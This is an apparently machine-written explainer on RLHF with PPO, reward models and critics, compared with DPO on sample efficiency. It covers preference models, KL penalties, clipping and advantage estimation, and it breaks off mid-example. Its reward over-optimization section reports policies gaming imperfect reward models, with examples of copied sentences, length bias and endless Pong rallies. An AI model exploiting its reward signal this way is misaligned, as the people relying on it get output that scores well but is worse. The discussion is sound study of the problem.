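# RLHF with PPO, a reward model and a critic: how sample-efficient it is under sparse rewards, compared with DPO

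## The training problem, and what "sample" and "sparse" mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that its answers suit the people who use it. In its original form, developers first collect human judgements of which of two answers is better, and train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those judgements by scoring answers. They then train the language model to earn higher scores with a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO adds another network, the critic, which predicts the final score from a partial answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes both extra networks and fits the language model directly to the human judgements.

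Published accounts disagree about which method makes better use of its data. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, call DPO "generally more sample-efficient" because it learns from a fixed dataset and skips the computationally intensive sampling that PPO requires. A blog post, *Challenges of Sample Inefficiency (CSI)*, claims that PPO is more sample-efficient because it has a critic, uses it to estimate how much each part of an answer contributed, and trains on answers the model has just generated. The textbook gives a one-sentence explanation and no experiment, while the blog post reports one small experiment. Both claims can be true, but explaining why requires defining some terms.

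### Prompts, responses and the policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Someone supplies a prompt $x$, and the model produces a response $y$ one token at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and on the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})$$

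where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before position $i$. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a mapping, from a prompt to a distribution over responses, a policy. In this subject the policy is simply the language model under training.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text rather than doing what a prompt asks. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Natural Language Processing*, give the example of an instruction to summarize an article in three sentences; such a model would probably go on writing the article. The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning. People assemble prompts with good responses (a restaurant review with the label "Positive", an English sentence with its French translation), and training raises the probability of every token in the response, leaving the prompt's tokens out of the loss. This works well when someone can write down the right answer. It is harder to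 write an answer that shows tact or helpfulness, and people often find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write the ideal one.

Preference training therefore usually starts from the supervised fine-tuned model. Developers keep a frozen copy of that model, called the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy starts as an identical copy and diverges from the reference during training.

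### From comparisons to scores

The training data consists of comparisons, each a judgement of which of two responses to a prompt is better. Xiao and Zhu give the example of a customer whose order is late. One response apologizes and promises to fix the problem, the other says that stuff happens, and the apology is labelled as the better response. A preference dataset is a list of $n$ such cases, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyses a setup in which both responses come from the reference model.

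To get from choices to numbers, PPO-based RLHF and DPO both normally assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a score $r(x,y)$ and makes the chance of preferring one response depend on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the apology scores 1 point more than the shrug, the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})\approx 0.73$, so about 73 comparisons in 100 should favour the apology. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as scores of 102 and 101, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of a reward, only differences between responses to the same prompt. Comparisons are also noisy. With a gap of 1, each label has a 27% chance of favouring the lower-scoring response, so a learner needs many labels to distinguish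 a modest preference from no preference.

The Bradley-Terry model also does not distinguish between uncertainty and disagreement among judges. A 73% preference could mean that every judge wavers, or that 73 out of 100 firmly prefer one response and 27 firmly prefer the other. The model assigns the same score gap in both cases. *Challenges of Sample Inefficiency (CSI)* acknowledges that PPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model can neglect minority preferences, just as DPO can.

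### The objective that both methods share

Both methods aim at a policy that maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts. The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's own responses. A response that the policy never produces adds nothing to this term, however good it is.

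The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. Suppose the reference model gives some response a probability of 0.001 and the policy has raised it to 0.1. The log-ratio is $\ln 100\approx 4.6$, so with $\beta=0.1$ the penalty for that response is 0.46 points of reward. The response must score at least that much more than the alternatives to justify the increase. The penalty is needed because the score in the formula is normally an estimate. Far from the responses that people actually compared, a high score may reflect an error in the estimate, and without the penalty the policy would drift towards such errors.

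The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily moving away from the reference model counts against a higher score. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with scores 1 and 0, and the reference model gives them with equal probability. With $\beta=1$, the best policy gives the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$ it does so more than 99.99% of the time, and with $\beta=10$ only about 52%. The 73% matches the earlier Bradley-Terry figure because both come from the same link between scores and probabilities, which DPO uses to do without a separate reward model.

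The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents DPO as solving this same constrained problem with the same data, and *Challenges of Sample Inefficiency (CSI)* agrees that either method can reach the same optimal policy with enough samples. The dispute is over how many samples are enough. Shi and colleagues compare the results by computing $J$ with the true reward, the score that generates the human choices, regardless of which estimate each method trained on. Nobody can observe the true reward outside an artificial test, so practical comparisons use substitutes such as test results or new judgements.

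### What counts as a sample

Sample efficiency is the quality a method reaches with a given number of samples, or equivalently the number of samples it needs to reach a given quality. In preference training, "sample" can mean at least two different things, and people often confuse a third quantity with them.

One budget is human comparisons. Xiao and Zhu stress that this kind of annotation is costly, which is why developers sometimes have another language model do the labelling. Another budget is rollouts, the responses that the policy generates during training. Ordinary DPO uses none, since every response it learns from was already in the dataset. PPO needs a fresh batch for each round because its objective averages over what the current policy would produce, and the policy keeps changing. The third budget is compute, meaning processor time and memory. Rollouts use compute because the model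 has to run once for every token it generates, and the extra networks use more. *Navigating the RLHF Landscape*, a guide to these algorithms, lists four networks in the PPO setup: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model. Training updates the policy and the critic, while the other two usually stay fixed. DPO keeps only the policy and the reference model.

There is a tradeoff between these budgets. A team with 10,000 comparisons could use DPO to train on those pairs directly, passing over them one or more times. With PPO, it would train a reward model on the same pairs, then use that model to score, say, 200,000 rollouts without human involvement. Both runs use the same number of comparisons, but PPO also uses 200,000 rollouts, while DPO uses none.

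The opening claims are compatible because they count different kinds of samples. Xiao and Zhu say DPO needs fewer samples because it doesn't sample new responses, so they are counting rollouts, and DPO uses none. The experiment in *Challenges of Sample Inefficiency (CSI)* instead varies the number of preference pairs, labeled by the automatic judge of the programming site LeetCode, and grades the resulting models. PPO could well produce a better model than DPO from the same 10,000 pairs while also generating 200,000 responses that DPO doesn't need.

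However, neither claim is fully supported. Using no rollouts is efficient only if the resulting policy is about as good, and a fixed dataset can be any size, so using one is no evidence that DPO needs fewer comparisons. The blog post counts human comparisons but credits the critic, which trains only on rollouts and their scores. Additional comparisons can affect PPO only through the reward model, so if PPO does get more out of each one, the critic may not be the reason.

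The post also argues that DPO needs at least on the order of $m^n$ samples for accurate reward estimates, where $m$ is the vocabulary size and $n$ is the maximum response length. For 50,000 tokens and a length of 100, that is about $10^{470}$, more than any method could train on. The estimate would apply to a learner that treated every response as unrelated to the others, but a single update to a neural network shifts the probabilities of many similar responses at once.

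DPO can also use fresh samples. In online DPO, developers repeatedly draw new pairs of responses from the current policy, have them labelled and train on them with DPO. If people do the labelling, each round requires both new rollouts and new human comparisons. When a program does the labelling, as on LeetCode, comparisons take almost no effort to produce, so their number may hardly matter.

### What counts as sparse

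"Sparse reward" also has at least three meanings in this literature, and a result about one is weak evidence about the others.

A feature-sparse reward depends on only a few of a response's many features. Suppose $d=1{,}000$ features describe replies to the customer with the late order, including length, vocabulary and punctuation, but annotators respond to only $k=2$ of them: whether the reply apologizes and whether it names a next step. The learner has to use comparisons to find those two among the thousand. Shi and colleagues build their theoretical case for RLHF on a reward of this kind. Their analysis treats a whole response as a single choice and contains no critic, so it provides no evidence for or against critics.

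A terminal reward comes only at the end of the response, so the earlier steps receive no reward of their own. *Challenges of Sample Inefficiency (CSI)* gives the example of a question about the volume of a box measuring 20 by 5 by 6 centimetres. The rejected answer states the right formula and substitutes the right numbers, but gives 500 instead of 600. A terminal reward penalises the whole answer, including the correct formula. The difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which tokens earned the score.

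In *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu call rewards from human feedback "very sparse" in this sense, but they don't see this as much of a problem. People often cannot judge a response until they have read all of it, and one accurate judgment may teach the model more than frequent unreliable ones. They are more concerned about multi-step reasoning, where they compare the learner to a student who is told only whether the final answer to a hard problem was right and so cannot tell where the work went wrong.

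When success is rare, almost every rollout earns the same low reward. If a policy writes a program that passes its tests only once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that all 64 rollouts in a batch fail is $0.999^{64}$, or about 94%. Every response in such a batch gets the same score, so the rewards provide no basis for favouring one over another. Terminal rewards don't always have this problem. A decent model will get the box question right most of the time, and a reward model that gives graded scores will separate even two mediocre replies. The problem occurs mainly on hard tasks with a pass-or-fail reward. More attempts increase the chance of finding a success, but they don't change the policy's underlying success rate.

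The components that distinguish PPO from ordinary DPO relate to different budgets and different kinds of sparsity. The entries below list what each component can affect, without claiming that it helps.

| Component | Human comparisons | Rollouts | Compute | Kind of sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Can change how many the method needs | Scores them without a person | One more network to train and run | Feature-sparse reward |
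| Critic | No direct effect | Can change how many the method needs | One more network to train and run | Terminal reward |
| Fresh sampling | None extra if a reward model scores the responses; more if people label new pairs | Spends them | Cost of generating every response | Rare success |

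## The reward model and the PPO loop, step by step

A reinforcement learning program may need thousands of hours of play to get good at an Atari game, far more than people can rate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people about a small sample of the program's behaviour and trained a reward model on their answers. The reward model then supplied the reward for the behaviour no one had watched.

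Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and took three to five seconds to pick the better clip in each pair. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons to train simulated robots and 5,500 to train Atari players, so people judged less than 1% of what the programs did. The robots learned through trust region policy optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, and the Atari players through advantage actor-critic (A2C), so PPO was not yet part of the method.

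With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true reward. Atari was harder, and on the game Qbert the program never learned to clear the first level from human comparisons. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. The method was meant for tasks like this, where success is easy to recognize but hard to write down as a formula.

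This early reward model scored every moment of a clip and added up the scores, so the policy received a reward at every step. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the robots did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest the learned reward was easier to learn from because it rewarded behaviour that usually comes before a success. Later reward models for language score only complete responses. They save human effort in the same way, but they don't help identify which part of a response earned the score.

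### From robots to language models

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using PPO for training. Labellers picked the best of four responses to each prompt. When the task was to continue a story in a positive or vividly descriptive style, 5,000 of these choices were enough for people to prefer the trained model to the starting model 86% of the time. Training used 2 million rollouts, or 400 per human choice. Quadrupling the choices to 20,000 made almost no difference, and on positive style, people preferred the model trained on more choices 52% of the time.

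Summarization was more demanding. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 choices, about one for every 33 rollouts, and got models that mostly copied whole sentences from the text. People liked the results, possibly because some labellers treated copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. A reward model learns such shortcuts because it is trained on the labellers' choices.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked more closely with their labellers and trained larger models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They released 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, and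 the comparisons took thousands of hours of labelling.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then moved from summaries to the whole range of instructions that OpenAI's customers submitted. They called the models InstructGPT and trained them at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three sizes. Labellers preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. The reward model's training set contained 33,000 prompts with ranked responses, and the PPO stage used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

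| Work | Trained system | Human judgements | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots; Atari players | 700 comparisons; 5,500 comparisons | TRPO; A2C |
| Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | 5,000 best-of-four choices for style; 60,000 for summaries | PPO |
| Stiennon and colleagues | GPT-3-style models, 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 64,832 comparisons | PPO |
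| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3, 1.3 to 175 billion | Rankings of 4 to 9 responses, 33,000 prompts | PPO |

These systems are now obsolete, but their training method is still in use. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduces the summarization work using Pythia language models of several sizes, and the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents PPO-style RLHF with the same parts.

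### Training the reward model

A language model ends in an output layer that assigns a number to every token in the vocabulary, and those numbers determine the probabilities of the next token. To make a reward model, developers take a trained language model, remove that layer and attach a scalar head, a small layer that outputs one number. If $h(x,y)$ is the network's final internal vector for a prompt and response, the score is

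$$r_\phi(x,y)=w\cdot h(x,y)+b$$

where $\phi$ stands for all the reward model's parameters, including $w$ and $b$. In Stiennon and colleagues' version, the head starts with random weights and the rest of the network comes from the supervised fine-tuned model. The network can therefore already process language well before it sees a comparison, which is probably why a few thousand judgements can be enough for a simple task.

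Training adjusts $\phi$ so that preferred responses get higher scores than rejected ones. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the labeller's choice. In the late-order example, if the reward model gives the apology 1.5 and the shrug 0.5, the gap is 1, the predicted probability is 0.73, and the loss is $-\ln 0.73\approx 0.31$. The loss would be 0.69 if the scores were equal and 1.31 if they were swapped.

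The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores has magnitude $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$. This is 0.73 when the reward model scores the rejected response one point higher, 0.27 when it scores the chosen response one point higher, and under 0.01 when it scores the chosen response five points higher. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the reward model ranks incorrectly, or correctly by only a small margin.

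The loss can't fall to zero if people's choices are noisy. When 73% of labellers prefer the apology, a perfect reward model has a loss of 0.31 on their choices and 1.31 on everyone else's. The average is 0.58, only a little better than the 0.69 from always giving both responses even odds. A reward model can push the loss on its training pairs below 0.58 by memorizing individual labels, but this makes it worse on new responses.

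Ouyang and colleagues ran into this kind of overfitting because of how they collected comparisons. Reading a prompt takes time, so they had labellers rank between $K=4$ and $K=9$ responses at once. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, since each response appeared in up to eight pairs and training treated each as a fresh example. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a single update and averaging their losses:

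$$\ell_K=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

This also saves compute. The reward model processes each of the nine responses once and reuses the nine scores for all 36 pairs.

Totals of human comparisons from different papers are only roughly comparable, even when all of them use the word "comparison". With 33,000 prompts, the InstructGPT rankings would yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, but pairs from one ranking are closely related, so a labeller who misreads one response can get eight pairs wrong. Ziegler and colleagues had labellers choose the best of four responses, which shows that one response beats three others but leaves the order of those three unknown. Their loss is the negative logarithm of $e^{r(x,y_b)}/\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}$, where $y_b$ is the chosen response. If the chosen response scores 2 and the others score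 1, 0 and 0, its predicted probability is 0.61 and the loss is 0.49.

After training the reward model, developers normalize its scores, because comparisons don't determine their overall level. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with labellers' demonstrations. Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change which policy is best. Ziegler and colleagues also scaled the scores to a variance of 1, which can change which policy is best because it changes the size of the reward relative to the KL penalty. Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$.

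Reward models trained this way match labellers' choices about as often as labellers match each other's. Ouyang and colleagues' model predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in its training data and 69.6% of choices by labellers it had not been trained on, while labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that accuracy rose by only about 1.1 percentage points with each doubling of the training data, from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8 points.

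### One round of the loop

Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues set up PPO's four networks in much the same way.

| Network | Starts as | When its parameters change |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | The supervised fine-tuned model | Never |
| Reward model | The supervised fine-tuned model with a scalar head | Before the loop, on human comparisons; frozen afterwards |
| Policy | A copy of the supervised fine-tuned model | In every round of the loop |
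| Critic | A copy of the reward model | In every round of the loop |

The critic and the reward model both output a single number, and in these pipelines the critic starts as a copy of the reward model, so the two are easy to confuse. Developers finish training the reward model on human comparisons before the PPO loop begins. They train the critic inside the loop, so human comparisons shape its starting weights, but every later update comes from rollouts.

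One round of training goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of prompts and have the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, generate a response to each. Store the probability it gave to every token.
2. Run the reward model on each finished response to get its score, $r_\phi(x,y)$.
3. Run the reference model over the same tokens and compute a KL charge for each one: $c_t=\beta\,[\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})]$.
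4. Give every token before the last the reward $-c_t$. Give the last token $r_\phi(x,y)-c_n$.
5. Run the critic at every token, and combine its predictions with these rewards to get an advantage $A_t$, which estimates how much better that token was than the policy's average at that point.
6. Go over the batch several times. On each pass, update the policy with PPO's clipped objective and update the critic so that its predictions move closer to the rewards the policy received.
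7. Discard the batch, make the updated policy the new $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and return to step 1.

Suppose a response has four tokens and a score of 1.5, $\beta=0.1$, and the tokens' log-ratios between the policy and the reference model are 0.5, −0.2, 1.0 and 0.3. The KL penalties are then 0.05, −0.02, 0.10 and 0.03. Subtracting them and adding the score to the last token gives rewards of −0.05, 0.02, −0.10 and 1.47, which add up to 1.34. Applying the penalty once to the whole response would give the same total, since a response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. A single token's penalty can be negative, as the second one is here, but the average penalty over the policy's responses can't be.

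The policy therefore receives a signal at every token, but the per-token penalties only measure distance from the reference model. The reward for quality, which is based on human preferences, arrives only at the last token, so step 5 has to spread it over the earlier tokens.

For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues trained on 2 million rollouts in batches of 512, which is about 3,900 rounds, and made four passes over each batch. The reward model scored all 2 million rollouts without anyone reading them.

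Training on customers' prompts also made InstructGPT worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by adding a term to step 6 that rewards the policy for predicting text from GPT-3's original training data. Most of the results they report for InstructGPT come from this variant.

### Why PPO clips its updates

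The passes in step 6 get more out of each rollout. Basic policy-gradient methods use each batch for one update and then discard it. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted to make several updates from the same batch. But after the first update, the policy is no longer the one that generated the responses and for which the advantages were estimated. Repeating the update can change the policy so much that it collapses.

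PPO keeps track of this change with a probability ratio for each token:

$$w_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy as it stands after the updates so far. The ratio is 1 before the first update. If a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy generated it and now has 0.13, the ratio is 1.3. PPO then maximizes

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(w_tA_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

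The clip function replaces any ratio above $1+\epsilon$ with $1+\epsilon$ and any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$. Schulman and colleagues suggest $\epsilon=0.2$, which puts the limits at 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose the token "sorry" has an advantage of 2 and its ratio has reached 1.3. The unclipped product is 2.6 and the clipped product is 2.4, so the minimum is 2.4. Raising the token's probability further doesn't change this minimum, so the token no longer contributes to the update.

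Now suppose updates for other tokens have accidentally lowered the probability of "sorry", so that its ratio is 0.7. The unclipped product is 1.4 and the clipped one is 1.6. The minimum is the unclipped 1.4, which still rises with the probability, so the update can help reverse the drop. Clipping only takes effect when a token's ratio has already moved past the clipping limit in the direction its advantage favours. For a token with a negative advantage, that direction is down.

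| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Minimum | Effect on the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Stopped: the probability has risen enough |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Continues: raises the probability |
| −2 | 0.7 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | Stopped: the probability has fallen enough |
| −2 | 1.3 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | Continues: lowers the probability |

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1. Clipping with $\epsilon=0.2$ averaged 0.82. The best setting that penalized large changes instead of clipping them averaged 0.74, and the version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, worse than the random policy. The policies were small networks with two layers of 64 units, so these scores don't carry over to language models, but the reason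 for limiting updates from reused data still applies.

Clipping restricts how far the policy moves from its version at the start of each round, while the KL penalty restricts how far it moves from the frozen reference model throughout training. With clipping alone, the policy could take small steps and still end up very far from where it began after a few thousand rounds. Clipping doesn't need a critic, because any method of estimating each token's advantage will do. If PPO needs fewer rollouts than a simpler algorithm, its repeated passes over the same rollouts may explain some of the difference.

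### Reward over-optimization

A response can get a high score because it is good, or because the reward model overrates it. PPO makes both kinds of response more likely, since the score doesn't distinguish between them. If training continues long enough, the reward model's scores usually keep rising while the responses get worse. Researchers call this reward over-optimization, or reward hacking.

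High average accuracy does little to protect the policy from a reward model's errors. Suppose 1,000 responses are equally likely under the reference model and equally good, and that the reward model scores 999 of them correctly and overrates the last one by 5 points. Its average error is 0.005. The policy that maximizes the shared objective multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales. With $\beta=0.5$, the overrated response goes from 0.1% of the policy's output to about 96%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that a reward model has to be reliable on the responses that optimization moves the policy toward, and that good predictions on existing labels don't guarantee this.

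Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and had labellers compare the summaries with human-written ones. As the penalty weakened, the summaries improved at first, then got worse, and eventually higher reward-model scores went with lower human ratings. Their later reward models also undervalued shorter summaries. When labellers edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length reduced people's preference for them by about 5 percentage points.

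Human judgements are too expensive for measuring this effect precisely. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model whose scores counted as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them, then ran PPO against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

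$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ are fitted constants (the latter is unrelated to the KL coefficient $\beta$). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\log d=\alpha/\beta_{\text{RL}}-1$. For illustration, take $\alpha=1$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}=0.5$. The gold score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is about 7.4, and by 55 it has fallen back to zero, with nothing left of the improvement. If $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ falls to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and moves out to a divergence of about 20. Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta_{\text{RL}}$, so PPO could safely go further against them and gained more by doing so.

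Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to it.

This limits how far rollouts can substitute for comparisons. A team with 10,000 comparisons can generate 200,000 rollouts or 2 million, and up to a point the extra rollouts will improve the policy. Beyond that point they make it worse, because they increasingly train the policy to exploit the errors of a reward model that is still based on the same 10,000 comparisons.

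A recent result puts numbers on the limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper bound on how much true reward any policy can gain from $M$ comparisons within a KL budget $K$:

$$\Delta\le\sigma_R\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible responses that would suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the bound. Once the KL budget exceeds the logarithm, only new comparisons can raise the bound, and they raise it slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises it by 11% with $p=1$ and by 20% with $p=0.01$. Moving further from the reference model has no effect on the bound at that point.

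The proof assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so knowing that one response is good doesn't help predict the reward of a similar one. Real reward models do generalize between similar responses, so the formula could easily have failed in practice. Aouad and colleagues tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain on new prompts closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted about equally well, but $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse. The trend held when they added noise that changed a third of the labels.

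The experiment is less informative about data collection than the range of $M$ suggests, because Aouad and colleagues held the number of comparisons at 300 per prompt and varied the number of prompts from two to 1,000. Spreading 300,000 comparisons over 30,000 prompts might give a different curve. They either picked the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 responses from the reference model or reweighted those responses by their scores, and didn't run PPO. They leave human labels and policy training to future work.

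Gao and colleagues compared PPO with picking the best of many responses, and PPO used far more KL divergence for the same improvement. A KL budget that suits one method is therefore a poor guide for the other. The slow growth with $M$ probably holds for PPO too, since the bound covers any policy that meets the assumptions, but these curves don't show when to stop PPO training.

### Remedies and their limits

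The usual remedy is to keep the policy close to the reference model with a KL penalty, or to stop training early. Gao and colleagues found that the two had much the same effect. At any given distance from the starting policy, runs with a KL penalty had about the same gold score as runs without one. They warn that this result could depend on their settings.

Choosing when to stop also requires a measure of true quality, which the reward model can't provide. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends evaluating the final system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests. Those judgements use the same human labelling budget as the training comparisons, so a fair count of the labels PPO needs should include them.

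Other remedies change the reward. Developers can lower the scores of responses that the comparisons provide little information about, for example by training several reward models and penalizing responses that receive widely different scores. This only catches errors that the models don't share. If long replies won most of the comparisons, every reward model trained on them will probably overrate length. Developers can also cap the reward so that extreme scores bring no further benefit. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that neither limiting the policy's movement nor reshaping the reward is enough alone, because slower optimization doesn't repair an unreliable reward and a reshaped reward still fails under enough optimization pressure. It recommends combining the two.

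Collecting new comparisons during training deals with the cause more directly, because people then judge the responses the policy has started to produce. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the beginning of training, their Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during summarization training, and on Reddit posts people preferred the result to the version without new comparisons 71% of the time. The new comparisons made no difference on the style tasks. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons used responses from the supervised models, and some used responses from policies already trained with PPO.

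*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimization also occurs in DPO and related methods, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. The study used GPT-4 to judge quality and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO also described how these methods' win rates changed as the policy moved away from the reference model.

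## The critic: spreading one final reward over many tokens

The reward model gives a 500-token response a single score, but PPO needs an advantage for each token. PPO estimates these advantages using a critic, which predicts the final score from the text so far. A token gets credit if the prediction rises after it and blame if the prediction falls.

### What the critic predicts

The critic tries to learn the value function, which is the average final reward over all the ways the current policy might finish a partial response:

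$$V^{\pi}(x,y_{<t})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R\mid x,\,y_{<t}\big]$$

Here $R$ is the final reward, which can be a reward model's score or a 1 or 0 from a program that checks the answer. If the reward is 1 or 0, the value is the probability that the policy will succeed from this point. In the question about the volume of a box, the value might be 0.9 once the policy has written the right formula and numbers. If the policy then writes 500 instead of 600, the value drops to nearly 0, unless the policy tends to check its work.

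The value depends on the policy as well as the text. A strong model might finish a half-written proof correctly 90% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time. The critic therefore has to keep training alongside the policy.

Calculating the exact value at a token would require averaging over every possible continuation. Researchers can estimate it by having the policy finish the same partial response many times and averaging the rewards (Monte Carlo estimation), but this takes too much computation to do at every token. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, generated 5.9 million continuations to check critics at nine points in each of about 5,100 responses.

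PPO instead trains the critic on the responses it already generates. At every token, the critic predicts the final reward, and training reduces the squared difference between that prediction and the reward the response received. A single response is weak evidence, since its reward is 1 or 0 even if its chance of success was 0.6. But the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the average reward, so with enough responses the critic should approach the value function.

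### From predictions to advantages

Let $V_t$ be the critic's prediction just before token $t$, and $r_t$ the reward for that token alone. The one-step prediction error, which reinforcement learning researchers call the temporal-difference error, is

$$\delta_t=r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t$$

where the prediction after the last token counts as zero. Without the KL charges, every token before the last has $r_t=0$, and the last token receives $R$. For most tokens, the error is then just the change in the critic's prediction once the token appears. For the last token, it is the difference between the actual reward and the final prediction. If the critic were exactly right, these errors would be the tokens' true advantages.

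Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which comes from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), adds up the errors from a token to the end of the response, giving later errors less weight:

$$A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{n-t}\lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=0$, each token's advantage is its own one-step error. At $\lambda=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the sum reduces to $R-V_t$, the final reward minus the prediction before the token. The general formula also has a discount factor for later rewards, but researchers usually set it to 1 for language models.

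Suppose a four-token response earns a final reward of 1, and the critic's predictions before each token are 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9.

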